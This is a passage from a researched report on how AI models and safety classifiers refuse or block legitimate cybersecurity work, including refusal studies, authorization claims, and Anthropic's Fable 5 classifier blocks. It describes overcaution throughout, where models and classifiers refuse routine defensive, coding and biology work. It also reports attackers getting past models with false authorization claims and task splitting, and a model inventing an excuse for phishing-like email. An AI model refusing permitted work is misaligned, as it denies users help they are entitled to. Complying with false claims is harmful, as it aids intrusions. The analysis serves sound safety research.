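A feature this rare should therefore have an AUC near 0.5, even if it greatly raises the risk of refusal whenever it appears. The result confirms that attack words don't cause most refusals, but they may still affect the requests that contain them. Similarly, task category probably scored low because few requests fell into the categories with very high refusal rates.

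The high score for embeddings shows that refusals followed some pattern in the text. It doesn't show which pattern, because an embedding combines information about the topic, the job, the vocabulary and the amount of help requested. The models may have responded to any of these, and some may only be correlated with what the models responded to.

The score may also be too high. A student whose request is refused will often reword it and try again, so the data probably contain many near-copies. If versions of the same request ended up in both the training and test sets, a classifier could score well just by recognizing them. The paper mentions no step to prevent this.

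A second test looked at each request's ten nearest neighbours, the requests with the most similar embeddings. Among the neighbours of refused requests, 32.7 percent were also refused, compared with a base rate of 12.3 percent. Refusals cluster, but about two-thirds of these neighbours were answered, which may be partly because some went to a more permissive model. This suggests that rewording a refused request was often worth trying for a defender.

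### How far to trust the 12 percent

Campbell and colleagues used a program to identify refusals by their phrasing. To check it, three of them labelled 200 replies by hand. The program classified 50 percent of these replies as refusals, compared with 35 percent for the human labellers, and the two sets of labels matched on 80 percent. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

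The paper describes the 200 replies as a random sample, but a simple random sample would have included about 24 replies that the program had flagged as refusals, and this one had 100. The sample was presumably designed to include equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. If so, the published figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged replies were not refusals, and that the program missed 5 refusals among the 100 unflagged replies.

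In the full data, correcting the first error would remove about 100 of the 291 refusals. Correcting the second would add about 105, because there are many more unflagged replies than flagged ones, so the overall rate would hardly change. But the second estimate is based on only 5 cases out of 100, and allowing for chance, the true rate could be from roughly 9 to 18 percent.

The errors make the ranking of tasks less certain than the overall refusal rate. The program's list of refusal phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a good explanation of a computer virus would also use. If the program counted such explanations as refusals, it would have inflated the rates for malware analysis and perhaps for requests containing attack words.

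It is also unclear whether the 12.2 percent includes weakened answers. The paper says it does, but Campbell's blog post says that 12.2 percent were outright refusals and that the rate is higher with weakened answers included. Either way, a search for set phrases probably missed many of the vague answers.

The study's most serious limitation today is the age of its models. All three date from 2024, before OpenAI trained its models to give safe completions and before the strongest models had their current classifiers. The study is good evidence that over-refusal of defenders was common among models of that time, but it doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 refuses the same requests.

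### Earlier tests of over-refusal

Researchers had been measuring needless refusals for some years before the Scale AI study, mostly on general topics. XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process, uses handwritten prompts. Writing them by hand made it possible to target particular confusions but kept the test small.

OR-Bench (2024), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, is much larger because language models wrote the prompts, by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones that sound similar. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both. Safety training at the time mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other and did little to reduce both.

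CyberSecEval 2 (2024), by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, applied the idea to security by introducing a false refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound like requests for help with an attack. Campbell and colleagues point out that its prompts are synthetic, while their own came from people defending real machines.

FORTRESS (2025), another Scale AI benchmark, covers national security and public safety more broadly. Experts wrote its harmful prompts, and each has a benign counterpart. This pairing is close to the matched design that the competition study lacks, and lets researchers check whether a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more innocent ones.

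Synthetic prompts let researchers control what varies and know which answer is right. But they reflect what researchers imagine defenders ask, so a model that does well on them may still refuse a hurried, badly phrased question from someone whose server is under attack.

### What current models refuse

The most detailed figures on current models come from Saebo and colleagues, who tested ten models in November 2026 on requests about 430 known vulnerabilities. They counted two kinds of request as safe. The first was analysis, in which the model has to find and explain a vulnerability in a program's source code. The second was requests for the 157 proofs of concept in the lower half of their risk scale, which leave an attacker with most of the work.

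Five of the seven commercial models refused between 28 and 62 percent of these safe requests. The published rates are enough to work out the details for three of the five.

| Refusals by model | Analysis (430 requests) | Low-risk proofs of concept (157 requests) | All safe requests (587 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 209 (49%) | 157 (100%) | 366 (62%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 (24%) | 157 (100%) | 261 (44%) |
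| GPT-6 Astra | 5 (1%) | 157 (100%) | 162 (28%) |

Astra and Opus 5.5 would have responded very differently to a defender trying to understand a flaw. None of the three models would have helped a defender reproduce a flaw to test a patch, even where the proof of concept only crashes a program.

The 49 percent figure for Opus 5.5 is the share of analysis requests for which Anthropic withheld the model the user had asked for. The share that got no help at all was probably lower, because all but five of Opus 5.5's refusals in the whole test were switches to an older Claude model, which might still have given an ordinary user an answer.

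The figure is still surprisingly high. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model's safeguards allow users at every access level to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If the same rule covers Opus 5.5, most of the 209 stops were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard as well as the researchers'. If it doesn't, many of them may have been deliberate, and Anthropic and the researchers disagree about whether it is safe to let everyone use the model to find flaws in code.

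### Whether the refusals track risk

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right things. Saebo and colleagues therefore add the share of safe requests that a model answers to the share of risky requests that it refuses, and subtract 1. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.724. But a simple rule that answers every request for analysis and refuses every request for a proof of concept or exploit would score 0.733. Astra's service behaved almost exactly like this rule. It seems to have separated requests by type, regardless of how dangerous a particular proof of concept would be.

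The two commercial models that answered some requests for proofs of concept were not good at telling low-risk requests from high-risk ones either. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6 of the 157 low-risk requests and 35 of the 273 high-risk ones, which is a small difference in the right direction. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk requests more often than high-risk ones, at 93.0 percent and 75.8 percent. The three open-weight models each refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests. That makes them convenient for defenders, but they also succeeded on about 60 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

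Weidener and Brkić found a similar problem in biology using a closely related measure. The 19 models they tested refused from 0.1 to 94.6 percent of the same prompts. Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky requests from benign ones but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating the two, and it did not catch more of the dual-use requests. Nine models sometimes hedged but still helped, and a simple count of refusals would leave out those responses.

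The labels in the security test are also open to dispute. Pairs of the three experts who graded the proofs of concept gave the same grade only 52.5 percent of the time, although they agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4 percent of the time. Some of the 157 "safe" requests are therefore ones a reasonable expert would refuse. The researchers also ran each model only once. Neither problem is likely to fully explain the wide gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 on analysis, where the experts' grades were not used.

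### Other evidence on current models

*Pentest Tests*, a much smaller independent test, gave models six penetration-testing scenarios. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on all six before it ran any commands. Claude Fable 5 also refused all six, producing between two and six tokens each time. Six scenarios are too few to give a reliable refusal rate, and they involved breaking into systems, the kind of work both companies restrict most. The results still suggest that a professional tester without verified access should expect to be refused nearly every time.

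OpenAI's own figures also concern the most sensitive work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of a set of advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication. One published example asks for a tool that gets around the password prompts of the Mac's credential store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. OpenAI presumably wants the standard model to refuse this when an unknown user asks, so the 98.5 percent it didn't answer can't be treated as a rate of mistaken refusals.

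The same test does show some over-refusal in a model meant for professionals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to approved users, completed 57.3 percent of the requests. OpenAI says that security researchers had complained of the model's persistent refusals, and that it trained the successor partly in response. OpenAI's account implies that the model should have completed some of the remaining 42.7 percent for approved users.

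System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, offer mostly indirect evidence of how often models refuse ordinary security work. Anthropic says that on cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses legitimate ones more often. This shows that the trade-off persists in 2026, even between consecutive versions of a model.

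Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that rate covers benign requests in general. An average like this can hide a high refusal rate in one field. For example, if 1 in 100 benign test prompts concerned security and a model refused a fifth of those, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall rate. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, refused 0.23 percent of benign requests, and noted that these refusals were concentrated in a few areas, including cybersecurity.

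Some figures measure how much potentially harmful activity safeguards block, but not how many honest users they stop. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card, for example, that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that they can create friction for benign users.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has an example from another field. Its biology and chemistry tests mix dangerous questions with benign ones, but the score it gives for them is recall, the share of dangerous questions that the model refused. Grok 4.6 scored 100 percent on both, but like a HarmBench score, this can't reveal needless refusals.

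None of the 2026 tests above measures how often current models refuse everyday administrative requests, such as resetting a password on a locked server, auditing an Active Directory network or working out what an intruder did. Saebo and colleagues tested only work on software flaws, and their models refused much more often when asked to demonstrate a flaw than when asked to explain it. Most administrative requests involve no attack code, so the refusal rate for them may well be far lower than 28 to 62 percent. Repeating the competition study with current models would be a good way to find out.

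## Whether saying that the work is authorized helps

A defender who expects a refusal may claim authorization, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" or "this is our own server". The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In the student competition data, models refused requests with such claims more often than requests without them. But in logs that real attackers left behind, models dropped their objections after an unsupported claim of permission.

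### Claims in the student competition

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8 percent of requests with an authorization claim and 11.6 percent of requests without one. Among requests that contained attack words such as "payload", the rates were 50.0 percent with a claim and 28.7 percent without. The researchers suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that people who say they have permission are often trying to trick it.

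A request counted as claiming authorization if a keyword search found terms such as "authorized", "blue team" or "CTF" (capture the flag), or weaker signs such as "competition" or "our network". A student who asked how to block a port on "our network" would therefore count as having claimed authorization.

The groups are also small. The published rates imply that only about 130 to 140 of the 2,390 requests contained a claim, and that the models refused about 30 of those. The 50.0 percent figure appears to be 5 refusals out of 10 requests. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, so the data can't show that claims are especially harmful when combined with attack words.

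The gap between 21.8 and 11.6 percent is too large to be easily explained by chance, but, as with attack words, students may have claimed authorization when they wanted riskier help. They might also have added the claim after a first refusal, which would make claims most common in requests that the models were already likely to refuse.

The researchers' rewriting experiment is better evidence, because they removed the claims and kept the tasks the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, but that is only about 11 fewer refusals, and the rewriting changed more than the claims. For example, the student who wanted to try default passwords across a network had mentioned a "competition try-out" and training "our cyber athletes". The rewritten request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and enhancing "our skills", and Llama answered it. Both versions give an innocent purpose, so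 it's hard to say what the rewriting removed.

Chance may also explain some of the improvement. According to the paper, the researchers rewrote refused requests. Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so a refused request sometimes succeeds on a second try with no changes. If the researchers reran only the refused requests, some of the improvement came from asking again. They could have measured this effect by resending the original requests, but the paper doesn't mention such a test.

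### A controlled test with lawyers

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, though in law rather than security. The researchers gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench on subjects such as violence and illegal activity. In some runs, the user first claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the researchers used a setting that largely removes randomness in the models' responses.

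Both claims significantly increased refusals in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a claim, and adding one changed that number little. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after an opening instruction to ignore their usual restrictions.

The researchers then used 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Llama 3.1 refused 69.0 percent of the English versions when the user claimed to work for a supreme court, compared with 18.8 percent without that claim. In German, the claim raised its refusal rate only from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. Gemma 4 refused almost none of the paragraphs, with or without the claim.

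A model judging whether the claim was credible should have reached much the same conclusion in English and German. The uneven results suggest instead that the models were reacting to patterns in their training data. If so, an authorization claim in a security request may make one model more likely to refuse and have no effect on another.

These models are far smaller than the ones most defenders use, and "I am a defence lawyer" describes the user's role without saying that they have permission to do a particular job. But Google's Gemma 4 is a 2026 model, so the effect isn't limited to the generation of models the students used.

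### Claims that worked for attackers

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence team of the networking company Cisco, published a study of how attackers use AI. The team had collected prompt histories and other files that attackers had accidentally exposed online from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It found that most of the time, the attacker claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied. It found little sophisticated trickery.

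According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), attackers often used claims of authorization to persuade models that had initially refused. Many claimed to own the equipment. Others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

In one case, the claim didn't even fit the facts the model had. A man running a bulk email operation wanted to send people messages about their accounts with a service called Tubely. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up for Tubely, and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". He replied that Tubely had once had about 50 million users. The model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent reason why the address lists carried the names of other companies.

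Claims of authorization didn't always work. Another attacker said he was testing his home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. The model asked about the target and then built him a basic tool. It objected only later, when nearly 2,000 Android televisions turned out to be involved, and it kept objecting even though he insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines.

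These cases come from attackers careless enough to expose their logs, so they can't show how often such claims succeed. An attacker whom a model refused immediately would also have left little to study. Nobody sent the same requests without the claims, so it's unclear whether some of the models would have complied anyway.

### How both findings can be true

Even in the student data, models answered about 78 percent of the requests that contained an authorization claim. A claim can therefore make an answer less likely even when most requests that include one succeed. Talos observed that requests with claims often worked, whereas Campbell and colleagues compared requests with and without claims.

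Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 78 percent chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one answer 99 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, but persistence still helps. Defenders can retry too, but the student study counted each message separately, so it recorded a refusal even if the student got an answer a minute later.

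The timing of the claim may matter too. The students made their claims in the same message as the request, which may have drawn attention to how sensitive it was. The attackers often made theirs after the model had objected, in response to its concern. They also used coding agents, which could see the project's files and earlier steps, and this context may have made the next step look routine. Their models were probably newer as well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give current models the same security requests with no claim, with a claim at the start, and with a claim only after an objection, in both chat and coding tools.

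In *The story behind the intelligence*, Cisco Talos itself reports the opposite problem, that the guardrails on leading models increasingly block legitimate defensive work.

The two cloud-account requests that Linder and colleagues wrote show that announcing a bad purpose can lead to a refusal, but not that claiming a good one helps. Three leading models gave opposite answers to the two requests, and Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* attributes the difference purely to the stated intent. The paper's discussion implies that the refused version began with an openly malicious statement. In an appendix, Linder and colleagues print the request with no introduction and report that three leading models complied with it, so a user who gave no reason got the same assistance as one who claimed a good purpose.

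### Why developers distrust claims

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a false claim. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to target about 30 organizations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, broke into a handful of them.

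The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts, but it says the deception hid the operators for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

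Real penetration testers would describe themselves the same way. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos says it is hard to see how models can support red teams and vulnerability researchers while keeping out criminals who want the same help.

An honest claim of permission can even count against the person making it. It should reassure a model only if honest users make such claims more often than attackers do, and in the student data only about 1 request in 18 contained one. Suppose that attackers include a claim in half of their requests. A claim then makes the odds that the sender is an attacker nine times higher. If 1 percent of all senders mean harm, about 8 percent of those who claim permission do. Refusing them is then the better policy under the hypothetical grader described earlier, which penalizes harmful help 20 times as heavily as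 a needless refusal.

The attackers' rate in this example is invented, but the example shows that a model's distrust of claims of authorization isn't necessarily a training defect. If developers trained models to trust these claims more, attackers would also have more reason to make such claims.

Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure. They argue that models should be able to take authorization into account because, in real security work, it is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. That fairly describes a well-run organization, but the model usually has no authorization records to check.

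### What would count as proof

A model might try to test a user's knowledge instead. Abbas and Xu (2026) tried this in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* by posing as a developer of each of five assistants. All five rejected the claim alone. The researchers then asked the assistants to write questions that only a real developer could answer. Claude declined. ChatGPT wrote some questions but maintained that the answers couldn't establish identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded answers that the researchers had prepared partly from public documentation, and accepted the user as a developer.

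None of the three had any record to check the answers against. Accepting the claim didn't lead them to grant extra access in the follow-up tests, but a quiz is still poor evidence of permission, because a skilled intruder could answer questions about a server as well as its administrator could. Abbas and Xu conclude that proof has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a login system or a cryptographic credential, and that nothing said in the conversation should change what a user is allowed to do.

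Account verification is the most familiar kind of outside proof. Linder and colleagues suggest a range of checks, from basic registration to the identity checks that banks perform, with fewer restrictions on users who pass the stricter ones. These checks can show who opened an account and perhaps where that person works, but not whether that person has permission to test a particular server or is the one now using the account. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised business accounts.

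A scope document comes closer to proving permission. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of coding agents used for penetration testing, says that work outside test environments should take place only in authorized testing "with explicit written scope". Such a document could name the systems, the permitted methods, the dates and the testers. But an attacker could invent one and paste it into a chat. A digital signature would let the developer's service check that the holder of a particular key approved the document and that nobody has altered it since.

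Even if a user provided a signed contract authorizing the work, the service would still need to know that the signer had authority over the systems and that the user was one of the named testers. Many administrators wouldn't have such a contract. A company's only administrator doesn't normally write a contract before resetting a password, and an incident responder may have no time to get one signed.

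Operator settings are instructions from whoever builds a product on a model. A company could, for example, set up an assistant that only its security staff can log in to, and tell the model which systems they may test. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, uses these settings to tell the agent to treat the prompt as its scope declaration and stay within the web address given there. The settings also tell the agent to treat anything the target sends back as untrusted, so a web page can't widen the scope.

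Such settings can limit what an agent does, but they prove permission only if someone has checked the operator, because an attacker can be the operator. Cisco Talos found attackers who wrote blanket permission into the files that a coding agent reads as standing instructions or memory. One attacker had a settings file that approved 121 kinds of command in advance, including some for testing credentials against the services that issued them.

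The most practical way for the administrator locked out of a server to prove their authority might be to show that they control it. For example, before issuing a website's security certificate, a certificate authority may ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site. A developer could ask an administrator to do something similar through the company's cloud account. This would rule out someone who merely names another company's server, but an intruder who had taken over the cloud account could still pass.

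## Safety classifiers that block requests outside the model

A safety classifier may block a request even after the model accepts that the job is authorized. One user doing bug bounty work reported that the model accepted the bounty program's rules, and then a classifier blocked the next turn. This can happen because the classifier's decision is separate from the model's. To the classifier, the model's agreement is only more text in a conversation that is still mostly about breaking into a website.

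### What a safety classifier reads

A safety classifier can check the model's answer and everything the model reads, including the user's request and the earlier turns. With a coding agent, this also includes the files the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run. An administrator may type only a dozen words about failing logins, but the classifier also has to check the firewall rules, account lists and logs that the agent opens in response.

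Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage cyber safeguard. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The classifier's verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation, and Fable 5 itself takes no part in the decision.

The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it receives only the requests the probe flags. Suppose a probe flags 97 percent of malicious requests and 10 percent of legitimate ones, and the second classifier then blocks 98 percent of the malicious requests it receives and 10 percent of the legitimate ones. Together they would block about 95 percent of all malicious requests and 1 percent of all legitimate ones.

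To train its classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its safeguards into allowing something they should block. It then added attacks written by automated red-teaming systems. It gave more weight to long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. As a side effect, an administrator's long session on a compromised server may resemble the training examples more closely than a short security question does.

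### From a score to a block

A classifier typically scores how likely the content is to be harmful, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. For example, if a request to explain a suspicious script scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it passes when the threshold is 0.5 and is blocked when the threshold is 0.3.

The developer also chooses whether a request above the threshold leads to a refusal or to a switch to a weaker model.

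Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks, because most people who ask about security are honest. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 security requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91 percent of its blocks are mistakes.

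The table shows how the two kinds of error trade off in this example at three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Malicious requests blocked (of 1,000) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 999,000) | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 (80%) | 999 (0.1%) | 56% |
| Middle | 950 (95%) | 9,990 (1%) | 91% |
| Low | 990 (99%) | 49,950 (5%) | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 150 more malicious requests, but blocks about 60 more legitimate requests for each one stopped. Lowering it from middle to low stops only 40 more, and blocks 999 more legitimate requests for each. A developer might reasonably accept the first tradeoff and not the second, or might accept both if a single successful attack could shut down a hospital.

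These results depend heavily on the share of requests that are malicious. If that share were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 9 percent of blocks at the middle threshold would be mistakes. The real share is hard to know from outside the companies, and it probably differs a lot between a chat product and a coding tool popular with security researchers.

Even a 1 percent error rate may disrupt an agent's work, because the risk accumulates over a session. If each turn carried an independent 1 percent risk, a session of 100 turns would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. Real risks aren't independent and vary with the task, so wrongful blocks would be more common in a session spent investigating an intrusion than in one spent formatting spreadsheets, where they would almost never occur.

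### Why one passage can stop a whole session

A language model keeps no memory between turns, so each time the user sends a message, the program resends the earlier conversation, including any files and command output still in it. If the classifier checks all of this, a passage that triggered a block will probably trigger another on the next turn, whatever the user types.

*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a guide by an independent user of Anthropic's programming tool, collects complaints that fit this explanation. In one, printing a 17,000-line blocklist was apparently enough to cause a block. In others, even the message "ok" failed after the first block. The guide's explanation is an inference from such reports, and its author sells a newsletter on the subject. However, it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the classifier evaluates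 a conversation.

To continue after a block, users usually start a new session. They then have to supply the background again and pay for the model to reprocess it. On an unfamiliar server, that background may include an hour of findings about which services are running and what has been ruled out.

Anthropic has a good reason to check whole conversations, though, because attackers such as the 2025 espionage group split their work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A classifier that checked only the latest message would let both administrators and attackers type "continue" without being blocked.

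### The blocks in Claude Code in April 2026

In early April 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code had started refusing work it had done a few days earlier. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported that Tim Becker got the same error every time he tried to resume several exploit development sessions. Another user reported that Claude Code's agents failed when they encountered security-related content in a codebase, and a developer said the tool returned an error when he asked it to analyse its own source code.

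These reports describe different problems. Anthropic wants to block exploit development unless it knows who is asking, so Becker probably met a deliberate restriction. When an agent stops because the code it is repairing mentions security, that looks much more like a false positive.

Becker argued that the restriction was pointless because real attackers run models on their own machines and wouldn't reveal a valuable new flaw to Anthropic. That may be true of the most careful attackers, but the espionage group used Claude Code, and so did some of the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos later found.

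Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 the same month with real-time cyber safeguards. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists two categories that the safeguards block by default: prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or developing offensive tools. Professionals can apply for looser limits on high-risk dual use through Anthropic's verified access program, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

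The independent guide cites a count by The Register, a technology news site, in which reports of such blocks rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. The count covers complaints, so it doesn't measure the error rate. Claude Code may have had many more users by then, and publicity encourages people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. Still, reports reached about ten times their earlier level in the month of a new launch, which suggests that something had changed.

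Some of the complaints concerned ordinary work. One user was running routine audit commands on a server, another was installing firmware on circuit boards, and another was making their own software harder to attack. According to the guide, users found that the same work succeeded more often on Claude Sonnet than on Claude Opus. The guide includes no systematic comparison, so switching to Sonnet is at best something worth trying for a blocked administrator.

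The notice made matters worse by telling users that their request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy, because Anthropic can suspend people it suspects of violations. The *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, but an employee who has read only the notice could easily conclude that trying again might get the company's account suspended.

### Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

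Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first gave only to a small group of vetted partners, but it has additional classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when a request looks risky, Fable 5 automatically hands it to Opus 4.8.

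Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter asking Claude simple questions about cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 before answering. According to a notice shown to the reporter, the safety measures flag messages on "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may also flag safe, normal content.

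Security professionals soon complained too. A TechCrunch article, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes one researcher who wrote that "even asking for a code review" triggered the safeguards. In a Ukrainian version of the article by Syzov (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team says that Fable 5 refused anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo says that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker model. He suspects that the system reacted to keywords.

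Suiche was fairly forgiving about this. He thought catching too many people at launch and relaxing the limits later was better than catching too few.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* mentions a user's report that Fable 5 refused to help edit a résumé for an application security architect job. Like the complaints above, this is one person's report, so it shows that such a block can happen but not how often.

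In its later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic set out four categories of cybersecurity work and how it wants the classifiers to treat each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, log tampering | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
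| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

By this list, Suiche's request for secure code and Palmiotti's blog post were benign, so the classifiers made mistakes. A code review that looks for security flaws is usually low-risk dual use, a category in which Anthropic knowingly blocks a large fraction of requests. The classifiers may therefore have worked as Anthropic intended in the case of the researcher who complained about code review.

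When the classifiers block a penetration tester who has a signed contract, the block is a false positive in the ordinary sense because the request is legitimate. But Anthropic intends that block and wouldn't necessarily count it as an error, so a published error rate might not include it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, such as testing whether an attack can get past antivirus software.

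How much a user loses from the switch to Opus 4.8 depends on the work. The switch should hardly matter to someone who wants a summary of a blog post. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags for progress toward a working exploit, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. A tester switched to Opus 4.8 would therefore have a model that makes about half as much progress on this kind of task, assuming its own safeguards don't block the request.

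### What the published rates measure

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says that Fable 5 switches models in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This figure counts correct switches as well as mistaken ones, and covers biology and chemistry as well as security, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The Executive Brief's headline makes it sound as if Anthropic had admitted blocking "Hello" in up to 5 percent of sessions, which conflates individual complaints with the figure for all switches.

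The figure could also be this low even if the classifiers interrupt defenders very often. If 3 percent of sessions involved security or biology and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, Anthropic could still truthfully report a rate below 5 percent. An administrator would learn much more from a rate for sessions that involve log files, access permissions or patches.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June 2026, comes closer to measuring a real false-positive rate. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36 percent.

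The safeguards blocked 43 questions, all on biology, chemistry or medicine. They blocked all 15 questions on high school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security.

That last result counts against Suiche's suspicion about keywords, since exam questions on computer security are full of them. But the sample was only 15 questions, and seeing no blocks is consistent with a true block rate of up to about 18 percent. The questions also tested knowledge and required only a single-letter answer, which is very different from reading the logs of a hacked server.

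The larger test by Saebo and colleagues used a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, and much more technical work. The model's safeguards stopped about half of the requests to analyse source code. Together, the two tests suggest that Anthropic's cyber classifiers react more to work on real code than to the topic of security. That would fit the emphasis on agent tasks in the classifiers' training, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same model both kinds of request.

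Anthropic's published figures cover attacks better than ordinary work. Its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, or more than 99 percent. Judging whether the threshold is sensible also requires knowing how often the same classifiers interrupt ordinary debugging and administration.

### Why Anthropic accepted more false positives

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it knew the blocks would frustrate people, but accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available. On this view, the alternative to an overcautious Fable 5 was to withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic had done with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognized some benign requests would be blocked at first and was working on improvements.

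Blocking a safety margin of probably harmless requests also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic observes that many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behaviour. If the classifiers start blocking well before requests become dangerous, a narrow jailbreak may only unlock help that falls within the margin, which is mostly harmless. Without the margin, the same jailbreak might unlock help that is useful in an attack.

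Events in June showed how this reasoning can make things worse for defenders. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

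Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The company acknowledged that the classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

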